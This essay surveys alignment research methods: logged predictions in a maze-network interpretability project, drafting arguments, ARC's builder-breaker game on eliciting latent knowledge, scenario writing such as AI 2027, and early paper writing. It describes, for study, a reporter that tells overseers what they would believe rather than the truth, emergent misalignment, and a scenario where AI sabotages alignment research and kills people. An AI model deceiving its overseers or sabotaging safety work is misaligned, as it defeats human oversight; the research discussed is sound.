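In 2023 Alex Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer collected predictions about their alignment project. They were studying a network that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. The team wanted to know what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere, and what inside the network produced that behaviour. Turner favours shard theory, the view that a trained network has several influences on its behaviour that become active in different situations, rather than a single goal.

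The three wrote down individual predictions as they worked, and before publishing the results they posted the questions for other people to answer. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner (TurnTrout) asked readers which features of a maze would matter and how likely various outcomes were, such as the team being able to redirect the mouse by editing a tiny share of the network's activations. He promised to publish even if the results were unimpressive, so readers could not guess from the post's existence that the methods had worked.

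At least six readers answered in the comments. One had already discussed the results with the team and tried to answer without using that knowledge. If Fischhoff and Beyth are right, this is hard to do.

Four readers gave probabilities of 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80% that the network had one objective that it planned over. The team concluded that it did not, so three of the four predicted well. Four readers gave probabilities of 50%, 65%, 90% and 90% that something that steers the mouse would be stored in an obviously readable form, so that changing it would change where the mouse went. The team found groups of activations about halfway through the network that tracked the position of the cheese. By setting a single activation in one group to a high value, the team could often draw the mouse to a chosen spot, most reliably towards the upper right.

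A fifth reader gave that question 99% if it included early detection of the cheese and 15% if it meant information close to the network's output, though the people who wrote the question had thought it was clear enough. The activations are about halfway through the network, so this reader was either almost perfectly right or badly wrong, depending on which meaning applied.

### Scoring the predictions

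The Brier score turns a list of probabilities into one number. For N yes-or-no predictions it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Squaring the errors rewards people for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 100% raises the expected score to 0.30. Without squaring, the forecaster would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so exaggerating would give a better expected score.

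One reader of Turner's post also answered more detailed questions about mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top right split. The team's statistics are relevant to four of these answers. Each gave the reader's probability that the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese under a certain condition, with the other factors held fixed.

| The mouse is likelier to take the cheese when… | Probability given | Did the team find this? | Squared error |
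| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the cheese is close to the decision square in a straight line | 0.70 | Yes, on weak evidence | 0.0900 |
| the cheese is close to the decision square along the path | 0.73 | Yes | 0.0729 |
| the cheese is close to the top-right square in a straight line | 0.90 | Yes | 0.0100 |
| the decision square is close to the 5×5 corner in a straight line | 0.40 | No | 0.1600 |

The errors average 0.083, much better than 0.25, but the result in the first row is uncertain. The team's original analysis supported the first three effects and found the reverse of the fourth, which puzzled the team because it had expected the fourth to hold. In a more careful follow-up, Peli and Alex found strong evidence for the second and third effects but only weak evidence for the first, and they attributed the reversed fourth to a statistical artefact. If the first effect turned out not to exist,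 the reader's average error would rise to 0.18.

The first effect, Turner's favourite, is now the least secure of the three. He had proposed testing it before the project began because shard theory predicted it. Anyone who had read only the original write-up would have counted it as a clear win for the theory.

Four related predictions are far too few to separate skill from luck. Scores are also comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because a researcher can score well by making easy predictions, such as predicting every day that the server will still be running.

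The changes of mind may be the more useful part of the record. Turner logged a 60% chance that his way of editing the maze network could also change a language model's values without retraining it. On 4 March 2023 he cut that to 35% because some similar edits had failed on the maze network, and five days later he raised it to 65% after seeing more results. He now considers this his most successful prediction, and without the record he could easily have forgotten that he once lowered it to 35%.

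A commenter on the original post suggested writing down not only probabilities but also what one expects if a given assumption holds and what one expects if it doesn't. Without these expectations, someone whose prediction failed can still easily explain the failure away and keep the assumption they like best. The chatbot team's table includes them for its three explanations.

### Surveys and fixed questions

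In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave much more generally, and may say, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The researchers who reported this surveyed experts before publishing. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 follow-up, the answers showed that the result was highly unexpected.

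Once the result is known, people can easily explain why it was obvious, perhaps by saying that the model had learned to play a villain. Without the survey, many readers might sincerely remember having thought so. The survey shows that the result was news to the experts, but not that it is correct, because a number that came from a bug would also have surprised them.

The same line of research also used preregistration to protect a measurement. Researchers who choose their test questions after seeing a model's replies can end up with the questions that drew the most alarming answers. To avoid this, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reused 48 questions that earlier researchers had preregistered, and asked each one 15 times. Preregistering the questions still left the grading open to dispute, so the team rewrote the instructions for the AI model that graded the replies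 and compared the results with those from the original instructions.

### When there is no hypothesis yet

Much research, including Nanda's exploration stage, happens before anyone has a hypothesis to register. Chamberlin wanted "First full facts, then interpretations." A researcher who has to make a prediction at this stage may invent a theory to base it on and then become attached to that theory.

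Something like this happened in the maze project, where the team expected the network to have two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top right. When the mouse settled somewhere else, the team treated the maze as an exception. They accepted only late in the project that there were too many exceptions and that the network's goals were richer than the two they had expected. Writing predictions down had not prevented this and may even have contributed to it.

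The usual reply is that a prediction can be much smaller than a theory. Before opening a chart, a researcher can guess in ten seconds whether the line goes up, or how many of 100 replies will be refusals. If the guess is badly wrong, the result is worth investigating next. Rahtz's habit of imagining that a run has failed doesn't require a theory of the model either. Such guesses also don't have to slow exploration down. The maze team made its predictions and then looked at as much data as it liked. Turner was once too excited to make a prediction, just before the edit that let the team steer the mouse with a single activation.

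This reply works for small guesses, but it doesn't justify making a team commit to two or three grand explanations in its first week. A list of oddities is probably more useful then than a list of hypotheses, and the maze team could have recorded its exceptions in one.

Once exploration has produced an idea, fresh data can test it. The maze team watched videos of the mouse, noticed three things that seemed to affect its choice, and fitted a formula to 8,000 mazes. On 2,000 other mazes, the formula's predictions of whether the mouse would reach the cheese were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "yes". However, the team appears to have used accuracy on those 2,000 mazes to decide which factors to keep, so the mazes were not entirely fresh. It could easily have generated another thousand after settling on the formula.

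A researcher working on a conceptual argument can't generate another thousand cases to test it. The closest equivalent may be the practice of the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who writes down a hypothesis early in an investigation and expects to revise it as he finds problems while drafting.

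## Drafting an argument to find out whether it holds

In *Learning By Writing* (2022), Holden Karnofsky recommends writing about a big question early, whereas most people read until they feel qualified to have an opinion. He reads a few prominent pieces, writes a defence of an answer he knows is premature, and chooses what to read next based on the weakest points of that defence. He then revises the answer or switches sides, repeats this many times, and finally asks other people what he has missed.

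### Has life got steadily better?

Karnofsky illustrates the method with the claim that life has gotten gradually and consistently better throughout human history. He looks for claims like this, which would matter if true and which he can't give a concrete reason to reject.

He began with the relevant parts of Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and *Enlightenment Now*, then looked for critics who disputed that life had improved. Most of the criticism he found was about how peaceful hunter-gatherers had been.

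Karnofsky then wrote down his first answer, which was that life had improved throughout history. He argued that the best data came from the last few hundred years, and that there was no evidence that hunter-gatherers had lived better. The data showed that they were very violent, so it was reasonable to assume that the earliest times followed the same upward trend. Even this simple paragraph took him real effort to write. He makes this kind of draft as bold as he can and tries to rebut every counterargument. The draft usually fails almost immediately, but it gives him something to investigate.

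Next he listed the weaknesses. All his charts came from books that might be biased, and other charts might show the opposite. He had only skimmed the critics. And even if hunter-gatherers were violent, other parts of their lives might have been good, as Wikipedia seemed to suggest.

The draft helped him choose what to check. It relied on so many charts about recent centuries that examining any one closely would hardly matter, but evidence from before farming, or a completely different collection of charts, could overturn the whole claim. Someone who tries to master both sides before writing has no such guide. "Has life got better?" involves a separate debate for each measure of well-being in each period, so ten measures and five periods would make 50 debates.

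Karnofsky soon reversed his position. In the new version, hunter-gatherers had got some important things right, such as gender relations and mental health. Agriculture had destroyed these advantages, and humanity had been slowly recovering ever since. He often switches sides like this before anything has convinced him that he was wrong. He finds that he gets further by comparing the best arguments for both sides than by trying to be even-handed from the start.

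To build the best case for the new version, he looked into the evidence on violence and gender relations, and he changed his mind about both several times. He came to think that gender relations before agriculture were probably bad, though the evidence is far from conclusive. He also came to think that violence was high before agriculture, probably got worse after it began, and fell at some unknown later point. He now rejects both of his original versions, because the rise in violence doesn't fit steady improvement and bad gender relations before farming don't fit a lost golden age.

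He asks for feedback only when he can no longer easily tear apart his own draft. He starts with people he knows, then goes to experts and the public. Publishing means that he can't easily find more problems, not that he is sure he is right.

Chamberlin thought researchers with a single hypothesis grow fond of it, so he would have worried about the first draft. Explaining a claim can also strengthen belief in it. If Karnofsky had stopped after one round, he would have had a fluent defence of something he now thinks is false. So switching sides is probably the most important step in the procedure and the one a busy researcher is most likely to skip.

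### What the procedure costs

Karnofsky describes the work as exhausting and "a bit of a mental health gauntlet". After reading, he constantly feels that he knows what he thinks, then starts writing and finds that he doesn't. He could spend a lifetime on any subquestion, so he has to keep interrupting himself to ask whether it matters. After a massive investigation, he often realises that most of it was unnecessary. He can't predict when a project will finish, and about half the time he ends up agreeing with the experts or conventional wisdom anyway.

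His follow-up post, *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, warns that too much virtue can be a problem in this kind of work, because people who hold themselves to their own deadlines or insist on rigour for every subtopic can drive themselves nuts.

He describes having to decide, when a draft depends on a difficult point, whether to investigate the point or reword the claim so that it no longer depends on it. Rewording is fine if the narrower claim is what he cared about all along. But the decision needs particular care, because a writer can also reword to escape every objection, until the claim is hardly worth making. Keeping the old versions, with a line on why each one changed, makes it easier to see which has happened.

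The evidence that the method works is Karnofsky's own experience and praise from readers. One admirer wrote that they had meant to try it since reading the post two years earlier but still hadn't. Skipping the procedure may be reasonable for a claim that won't affect any decision. It makes more sense to use it for a claim on which a research team is about to spend a year.

### Describing how a belief arose

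In *How To Write Quickly While Maintaining Epistemic Rigor* (2021), independent alignment researcher John Wentworth describes people who write down an interesting idea, realise they aren't sure it is true, and go looking for evidence. The search keeps growing, and they never publish.

He advises writers to stop trying to justify a belief and to describe accurately what led them to it. This is faster because the writer already has the necessary facts. It also lets readers judge the process. Someone who says there is a cat in a box may be right by luck, but if they explain that they shook the box and heard a meow, readers can decide whether to copy the method.

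Suppose a member of the imagined chatbot team believes that the chatbot becomes less careful in long conversations. They could spend two days looking for papers that support this. Or they could write:

> I think the chatbot gets less careful in long conversations. I noticed it in two of the thirty I read on Monday, and both were about medicines. I half expected it, because a colleague had complained about the same thing. I haven't looked for conversations where it got more careful.

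This takes five minutes, and a colleague can see straight away how little evidence there is. They can also see that the next step is to read more conversations, including some that aren't about medicines.

Wentworth gives an example in which the order of events changes how much a reader should believe. He wondered what had limited the size of premodern empires, and found that the big ones mostly peaked at about 60 to 80 million people. He then checked when the United States passed 60 million, and found that it was at the 1890 census. Officials had expected a hand count of the results to take more than ten years, so they had to automate it. Perhaps large empires had run into limits on how much information they could process.

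He had little confidence in this theory because he thought of it after seeing the data. The same facts would have been impressive if he had first predicted that modern countries would have to automate at about the size where old empires stopped growing. A polished essay with good footnotes could look the same in both cases. Kerr called this problem HARKing, and honestly stating where the idea came from fixes it without preregistration.

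Some beliefs are hard to trace. One reader pointed out that a person's opinion may rest on years of studying psychology, and that other people learn very little from hearing "I have studied this and it seems right." This reader translates such intuitions into terms the audience knows, and sometimes discovers while doing so that the belief was mistaken. Wentworth agreed that such beliefs are the hardest case for his advice, and thought translating them was especially valuable.

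It is less clear that the advice makes people faster. One reader who reviewed the post favourably couldn't recall it ever helping them write more quickly, but thought it had probably made their writing more rigorous. Another reader, AllAmericanBreakfast, argued in *Summary* that the post doesn't make clear when the advice applies, and that it may be most useful to people writing to themselves.

Wentworth calls one-sided persuasion a bad habit from high school, while Karnofsky deliberately argues one side at a time. These views are compatible if the one-sided drafts stay private. Karnofsky writes them to find out where the arguments fail, so they shouldn't be presented to others as his considered view. It would be better to send colleagues an account of how the belief changed.

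### A builder and a breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies alignment theory, has made this kind of self-criticism into a game. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) play both a "builder", who proposes a way to train an AI system, and a "breaker", who looks for a case in which it would fail.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is about how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows, even when people can't check. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras would show if a possible plan were carried out. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good.

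But a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake also produces a good video. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have computed that the diamond would be gone. So the researchers want to add a "reporter", a component that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

The builder starts the round by proposing to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI system runs the vault, so people can follow everything that happens and be sure of the right answers. The reporter learns to match those answers. The builder hopes the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger system does things people can't follow.

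The breaker then describes a possible world in which the predictor and the people represent the vault in different terms. The predictor might track what is at every point in space, while people think in terms such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". ARC models both representations as Bayes nets, networks of variables connected by probabilities.

The builder responds that in that world the reporter should learn to find the diamond among the predictor's points in space and translate its location into human terms. ARC calls this reporter the direct translator. The breaker replies that training could instead produce a human simulator, a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that.

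| What happens | Does the training data include cases like this? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A robber carries off the diamond in full view | Yes | "It's gone." | "It's gone." |
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | "It's there." | "It's there." |
| A perfect fake replaces the diamond | No | "It's gone." | "It's there." |

Both reporters get perfect scores in training, so their scores are no reason to expect training to produce the honest one. If people mislabel an example, the human simulator scores higher than the honest one because it copies the mistake.

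The builder's last option is to argue that the breaker's world makes no sense, for instance because real neural networks are messier than Bayes nets. But Christiano and colleagues require only that the case be possible, however unlikely. They also think it would be strange if a good method worked on messy predictors and failed on a tidy one. So the breaker wins, and the builder has to propose something new.

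The next proposal is to have a person run the vault and try to fool other people, then train the reporter on that person's labels. If the camera has a hundred flaws and the operator exploits the ninth, an observer may well miss it, so a reporter that imitates the observer will now get some answers wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter passes training but still fails when the AI system uses a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

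Two more attempts to improve the training data failed in similar ways, including one that gave people AI assistants to help them understand more. ARC concluded that better data would not be enough by itself. In the rules for a later contest, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it said that a solution would probably have to take account of the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

So the game can produce a result without an experiment. To turn "train it to be honest" into a plan, someone has to write down which examples the reporter sees and which answers earn a reward. Another person can then ask what else would earn the same reward.

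Some rules keep the argument focused. The breaker has to describe a failure in which the model understands the question but gives a plainly wrong answer, even though it knows the answer is wrong, so borderline cases don't count. Both players can leave out details as long as they can supply them when challenged, just as a mathematician should be able to expand an informal proof.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit proposals under its written rules. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. ARC did not award the $50,000 prize it had offered for a proposal that was new to it and either especially promising or hard to break. Some entries contained new tricks or counterexamples, but most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it had not expected so much overlap. The rules may have worked well enough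 for strangers to reach the same ideas independently, but the examples in the ELK report could also have steered them in the same direction. The number of entries isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

Surviving the game shows only that nobody has broken a proposal yet. ARC also acknowledged in the contest rules that the game isn't "fully precise", so it had to judge who had won each round. Some people think the standard is too high. One commenter argued that a solution would need to rely on some feature of the model's structure, and that requiring it to work for every possible model rules out the most promising approaches. ARC uses this standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after AI outperforms people, leaving too little time to find another. It also hopes that simple worst cases will allow faster progress, because nobody has to wait for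 experimental results.

### Putting the future in date order

Scenario writing is another way to look for gaps in an argument. The writer turns a claim about the future into a sequence of dated events, in which every event needs a cause and everyone affected has a chance to react.

The best-known example in alignment is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland worked on it full time and Romeo Dean part time, and the writer Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. In the story, AI speeds up AI research until it can nearly automate coding in early 2027. China steals the leading American company's model, which leaves the company only a few months ahead. Within about a year of automating coding, AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The company finds signs that its AI may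 be sabotaging alignment research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company doesn't slow down, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down a little, switches to a safer kind of AI, and succeeds in aligning it.

Lifland said on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team had wanted a good ending that would still work if alignment took much longer than two or three months to solve. They tried for a while but couldn't write one that seemed realistic.

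The dates make the difficulty easy to see. Someone writing an ordinary essay can say that the leading company slows down and solves alignment, but if the company in a scenario is three months ahead and needs a year, the author has to say what the rival does for the other nine months. If the two governments reach an agreement, the author has to explain why they trust each other and give a date by which they do. The team found the necessary geopolitical assumptions very hard to make, so the published good ending depends on luck. In it, the company has only a few months and can't be confident that its improvements have worked.

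Several people who had thought about the question for a year failed to write a realistic good ending. Their failure shows that they didn't have a plan they believed in, which they might not have noticed if they had only discussed the question in general terms. It doesn't prove that no realistic good ending exists.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends the same test for policies. It argues that many proposals run into trouble when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. Suppose a proposal requires companies to pause when a model fails a safety test, and in March a model fails. The person writing the story has to decide who learns of the failure in April, and why the company is still pausing in July when a competitor has caught up. If the only explanation is that the managers are unusually brave, the proposal needs to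 give the company a stronger reason to keep pausing.

Writing a scenario also makes its authors commit to specific answers. When the *AI 2027* team asked what goals the AI would have, they first answered that they didn't know. They then wrote a list of hypotheses, published it as a supplement, and used the most likely one in the story. Lifland recalled giving that hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

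Choosing the most likely option every time can produce an unlikely story. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something really crazy happens. In any single month, the best guess is that nothing does. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a story without any is slightly less likely than one with some. He thinks *AI 2027* was probably too normal in this respect. But each particular strange event added to a story is improbable and easy for critics to attack.

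The main objection to scenarios is that a vivid story can feel more probable than it is. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine, but it can only lower the probability that the whole story is true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step plausible may well think the whole story is likely.

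Lifland told AXRP that an advantage of scenarios is that people find them more "pressing or real" than abstract arguments. This helps if the aim is to get people to read about a risk. But it is a problem for a researcher trying to estimate the risk, especially the one who wrote the scenario and has spent more time imagining it than anyone else.

The usual defence of a detailed scenario is that every possible future contains unlikely details, including the one that will happen. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* described the future the team thought most likely, but that the real one would probably be quite different in many ways. This is reasonable, but readers then need separate probabilities for the few claims that matter, such as when AI will automate research and whether it will share human goals. *AI 2027* provides some of these in forecasts that accompany the story. The team also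 wrote a second ending, partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident.

The story stopped matching those forecasts as the team changed its mind. The original timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the chance was 50%. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the story was still set around 2027. Lifland explained that the team could easily adjust the computing figures, but moving the main events by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. The year was also in the title.

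The project has since released *AI 2040*, and the team's views on timing have kept changing. A scenario writer could make such changes easier to handle by keeping a short list of the main assumptions and their current probabilities, and updating it even when there isn't time to revise the story.

### Keeping objections next to the ideas they answer

Long arguments branch. One objection can lead to three possible replies, two of which have problems of their own. A writer using an ordinary notebook has to choose which branch to follow and may never return to the others.

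The alignment researcher Abram Demski deals with this by using linked index cards. *The Zettelkasten Method* (2019) adapts a system from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose German name for it means "slip box". Every card has a permanent address that alternates numbers and letters. Card 11a goes between 11 and 12, and 11a1 goes between 11a and 11b, so there is always room for another thought. Cards can also refer to one another by address. The argument about the vault might look like this:

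| Card | Text |
| --- | --- |
| 11 | Train the reporter on easy cases and hope it stays honest on hard ones. |
| 11a | It could learn to say what a person would believe. |
| 11a1 | Let the person who planned the trick label the result. |
| 11a2 | Or install more cameras? (Added three weeks later.) |
| 11b | What if people mislabel some of the easy cases? That would make 11a worse. |

Small cards force Demski to break ideas into simple pieces and state how they connect. He writes for an imaginary reader who knows the field but won't let him leave an important term undefined. Once he has made a point clearly, he often sees what is wrong with it. Even when he feels he knows how the next few objections and replies will go, he writes them down because they often turn out differently.

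Demski estimated that the cards had at least doubled his research productivity and perhaps tripled it, especially in producing and developing early-stage ideas. He admitted that this was hard to measure, because other things had reduced his productivity so much that an outsider would not have seen any overall gain. The method might also have biased the kinds of ideas he had, and more ideas are not necessarily better ones. He says he often finds a critical flaw in an idea only when he writes it up for other people.

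In June 2020 Demski added that his card collection was no longer growing as fast as it had at first. He still found the addresses almost indispensable, but mostly for work over minutes, weeks or months. After that his notes went stale, and he preferred to start a new set. Stale notes matter less when the purpose is to test an argument, because a fresh start makes the writer explain everything again. Demski finds this annoying but often useful, because he notices new details.

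### Arguing in public comments

Other people can raise objections that a writer's imaginary reader doesn't. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), the independent researcher Wei Dai recommends getting them from online discussion. He was embarrassed to tell people that his research consisted mostly of commenting on other people's posts, but he noticed that his best ideas had come from mailing lists and forums.

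He gives several reasons why commenting works. When he reads a post intending to reply, he notices when he lacks background knowledge, and he wants to learn it to avoid asking a stupid question. An argument he invents to answer one post sometimes applies much more widely. Following many discussions at once lets him combine ideas from different people, which he says is how he arrived at updateless decision theory, an account of how a rational agent should choose. Commenting also feels more like play than work to him, though he suspects he may be unusual in this.

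Wei Dai doesn't compare himself with researchers who work in other ways, and someone who spends years on forums will naturally have most of their good ideas there. Still, it takes little effort to try, and he suggests that organisations consider paying people who do it well.

In the replies, another researcher argued that many fields have plenty of ideas and need people to show which ones work, often through long stretches of solitary effort. But the researcher thought forum discussion was the better strategy for alignment, which seemed to lack ideas more than papers. Wei Dai agreed that his advice wouldn't suit everyone.

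The other researcher also complained that two people may reach agreement through a long, winding exchange that nobody else will want to read. Wei Dai replied that someone could write a summary, and that most disagreements between traditional researchers leave no public record. The people running the forum later tried turning discussions directly into posts, but found that this didn't work very well without a larger effort to synthesise them. So a researcher who changes their mind in a comment thread should probably write a paragraph explaining why while they still remember.

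### What argument cannot settle

The same critic compared commenting to estimating a city's population. People can make better use of what they already know by debating it, but they could also carry out a census. Researchers can likewise argue about how much a change to a model would help it learn, or they can make the change and find out. More drafting is a waste of effort whenever the experiment would take less time than the argument. Experiments are more often the faster option now that AI agents can run many of them.

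ARC's game shows that an honest reporter and one that imitates people could get the same score in training, but not which of them training would produce. Christiano and colleagues say the answer isn't obvious. It depends on how real networks learn, and ARC expected that any method that survived the simple cases would eventually need experiments on messier systems. EleutherAI, a research group that runs experiments on models, takes up ARC's problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. ARC's game also doesn't measure how often a model would fail, because the breaker wins a round by finding a single possible failure. A company would also need to know the failure rate when deciding whether to use the model.

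Drafting can't settle a question when the evidence doesn't exist. Karnofsky couldn't say when violence began to decline because the records are too poor. People may also agree about the facts and still disagree about whether life has got better, because they care about different things. A draft can separate that disagreement from the factual ones, but it can't settle how much a peaceful life is worth compared with a long one.

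Claims about future AI systems are especially hard to test, because the decisive evidence may arrive too late. Writing out the argument can at least help researchers find the assumption that matters most, for example that a model that is honest about easy questions will also be honest about hard ones. They can then test that assumption on a smaller model, using questions whose answers they know and have kept out of its training data.

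## Writing up results early

"Write up early" can mean drafting a paper while the experiments are still running, mainly to find out what to do next. It can also mean publishing results before polishing them, so that other people can use them sooner. A mistake in a private draft wastes a few days of the team's time, but strangers may build on a mistake in a public post.

### Drafting while experiments are still running

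Most researchers have an idea, do the research and then write the paper. In his talk *How to write a great research paper*, the computer scientist Simon Peyton Jones (2015) recommends swapping the last two steps. He argues that writing forces people to be clear and shows them what they don't understand. It also gives colleagues something to criticise while there is still time to change the work. According to Konat's summary of the talk, people who leave the writing until last find that weeks or months of programming were no use for the paper.

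Peyton Jones advises writers to begin with a list of contributions, each specific enough to be wrong, such as "We prove that the type system is sound" rather than "We study its properties." Each claim then needs evidence, which could be a theorem, a measurement or a case study, and the introduction should point readers to it. If a team writes the list before doing the research, most of the claims will still lack evidence, so the list also serves as a plan for gathering it.

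Jason Eisner, another computer scientist, gives students similar advice in *Write the Paper First*. He argues that a student who runs out of time is better off with a great story and incomplete experiments than with complete experiments and a sloppy draft. His advice is riskier in alignment research, where a company might rely on a well-told story about a safety method that nobody has finished testing.

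In *Whitesides' Group* (2004), the chemist George Whitesides treats a paper as a plan for research in progress. He wants his students to write an outline as soon as they can see the basic structure of a project. The outline contains almost no prose, just the figures and tables in order, with the hypotheses and conclusions that go with them. Where data are missing, the student marks the gap, describes the data they expect, and explains how they would interpret those data if the hypothesis were correct. Whitesides returns the outline with suggested changes, and they usually need four or five rounds, often with new experiments in between. He leaves out most of the text because rewriting a full paper is slow, and the text is useless if he and the student disagree about the data and how to organise them.

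An outline like this contains a dated prediction, which is useful for the same reasons as predictions in a log. But Whitesides also tells students not to worry if the data test another hypothesis better than the original. They should write down both and choose the best combination of hypothesis, objective and data, since much good science is "opportunistic and revisionist". Students can avoid HARKing by keeping the old outlines and saying in the paper which hypothesis came first.

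### Waiting for something to say

Peyton Jones's order probably suits research on programming languages better than empirical alignment research. Someone designing a language feature knows roughly what they want to build and prove, but a researcher who has just started reading a chatbot's answers may not know what the paper will be about.

Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) recommends waiting to write until the researchers have learned something insightful that they could explain clearly to someone else. To check, they can list what they have learned, show the list to another person, and ask themselves how comfortable they would be defending their evidence.

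Researchers should also check that the evidence is correct before they begin the paper. Nanda warns that many published papers are basically false or wildly misleading. He would ideally verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them, and re-implement the most important ones in a different way. He is also wary of results that only just pass the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, where p is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. He cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings. Findings with p at or below 0.005 replicated 74% of the time, but those with p between 0.005 and 0.05 replicated only 28%.

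Next, the researchers compress the project into one to three claims, each supported by one to three key experiments, and ask whether a claim could be false even if its evidence is true. They turn the claims into a short bullet-point narrative, then an outline of the introduction, then an outline of the whole paper. They draft the figures next and write the prose last. Nanda recommends getting feedback at every stage, partly because he can comment on bullet points much faster than on eight pages of dense prose.

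Nanda also suggests giving the research notes to a language model, asking it for the key points, and checking its answer for anything missing or misleading. A model can write a first draft for someone with writer's block. He advises against just copying this draft into the paper, but he finds that frustration with a bad draft can get a writer started. This may work less well as models write better drafts.

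A team can combine this advice with Whitesides's. An outline with blank figures takes little work, so the team can start one in the first month and write the full prose after checking the results.

### Three claims and a missing experiment

Suppose the imagined chatbot team thinks it has finished its experiments. It has given the chatbot 400 requests, each worded once like a test and once like a customer's message. Before writing any prose, the team puts its claims in a table.

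| Claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot refuses the same request more often when it looks like a test. | It refused 88 of the 400 requests in test style and 48 in customer style. | A second count by hand, since the script once mistook the answer "B" for a refusal. |
| Multiple-choice options cause most of the difference. | When the team removed the options, test-style refusals fell from 88 to 56. | Customer-style requests with options added. |
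| Safety tests make the chatbot look safer than it is with customers. | The difference between 88 and 48. | The same counts for dangerous requests only. |

The claim about multiple-choice options had seemed solid. Removing them got rid of 32 of the 40 extra refusals, or 80%. But the team has tried only three of the four possible combinations:

| | With options | Without options |
| --- | --- | --- |
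| Test style | 88 | 56 |
| Customer style | ? | 48 |

Nobody had thought to fill the empty cell, because customers don't send multiple-choice questions. Following Whitesides, the team writes down the results it might find there. If answer options make the chatbot refuse more regardless of style, adding them to the customer requests should produce about 32 extra refusals, for a total of about 80. If options matter only when combined with test-like wording, the total should stay near 48.

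The run takes an afternoon. A total near 80 would mean that the chatbot is mostly reacting to an answer format, which it might do even in a conversation that looks nothing like a test. The team would then have to reword its main claim and probably change the title.

The team can test the claim about safety by reanalyzing data it already has. If most of the extra refusals are of harmless requests, the tests make the chatbot look more annoying than it is, rather than safer.

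This kind of discovery seems to be common. In *When should you stop doing science and start writing a paper?* (2013), the biologist Claus Wilke says that anybody who has written a few papers will have realised, halfway through making a case, that one more experiment would make it much stronger. *Writing is like a proof* (2024), a lab guide from Emory University, warns that people who wait to write until they have "finished" their results will be disappointed to find analyses missing.

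In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez estimates that a paper usually takes two to four weeks or more, with first papers towards the long end. This includes more than writing, because researchers who have their main results may then realise that they need other experiments to understand what is going on or to make their point clearly. Nanda recommends switching to writing a month before a conference deadline if at all possible.

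Whether a month is enough depends on how long the experiments take. Perez tries to keep frequent experiments under about 16 hours so they can run overnight. A team that does this could run perhaps 20 rounds of new experiments during a month of weekday drafting. A team whose training runs take a week could run only four, so it should outline the paper much earlier.

These people all describe their own experience, and none of them compared projects that were written up early with projects that weren't. The missing cell in the table is easier to trust than the general advice, because anyone can check that the evidence doesn't cover that cell.

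### The grokking post of August 2022

Nanda has published results early himself. On 15 August 2022, he and Lieberum published *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which explained how a small network had learned to do a kind of arithmetic. Researchers at OpenAI had noticed that some networks first memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly become good at examples they haven't seen. They called this grokking.

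The network's task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. By studying its weights and activations, Nanda found that it was using trigonometry. It turned each number x into the waves cos(wx) and sin(wx), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and combined the waves for x and y using the identity

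cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy).

Adding 113 to x + y turns the angle through k full circles, which leaves the cosine unchanged. So 150 and 37 give the same value, and the network gets the remainder without dividing.

The post also argued that grokking is less sudden than it appears. The trigonometric method developed gradually while performance on new examples was still poor. Performance jumped only when the method was good enough for the network to drop its memorised answers.

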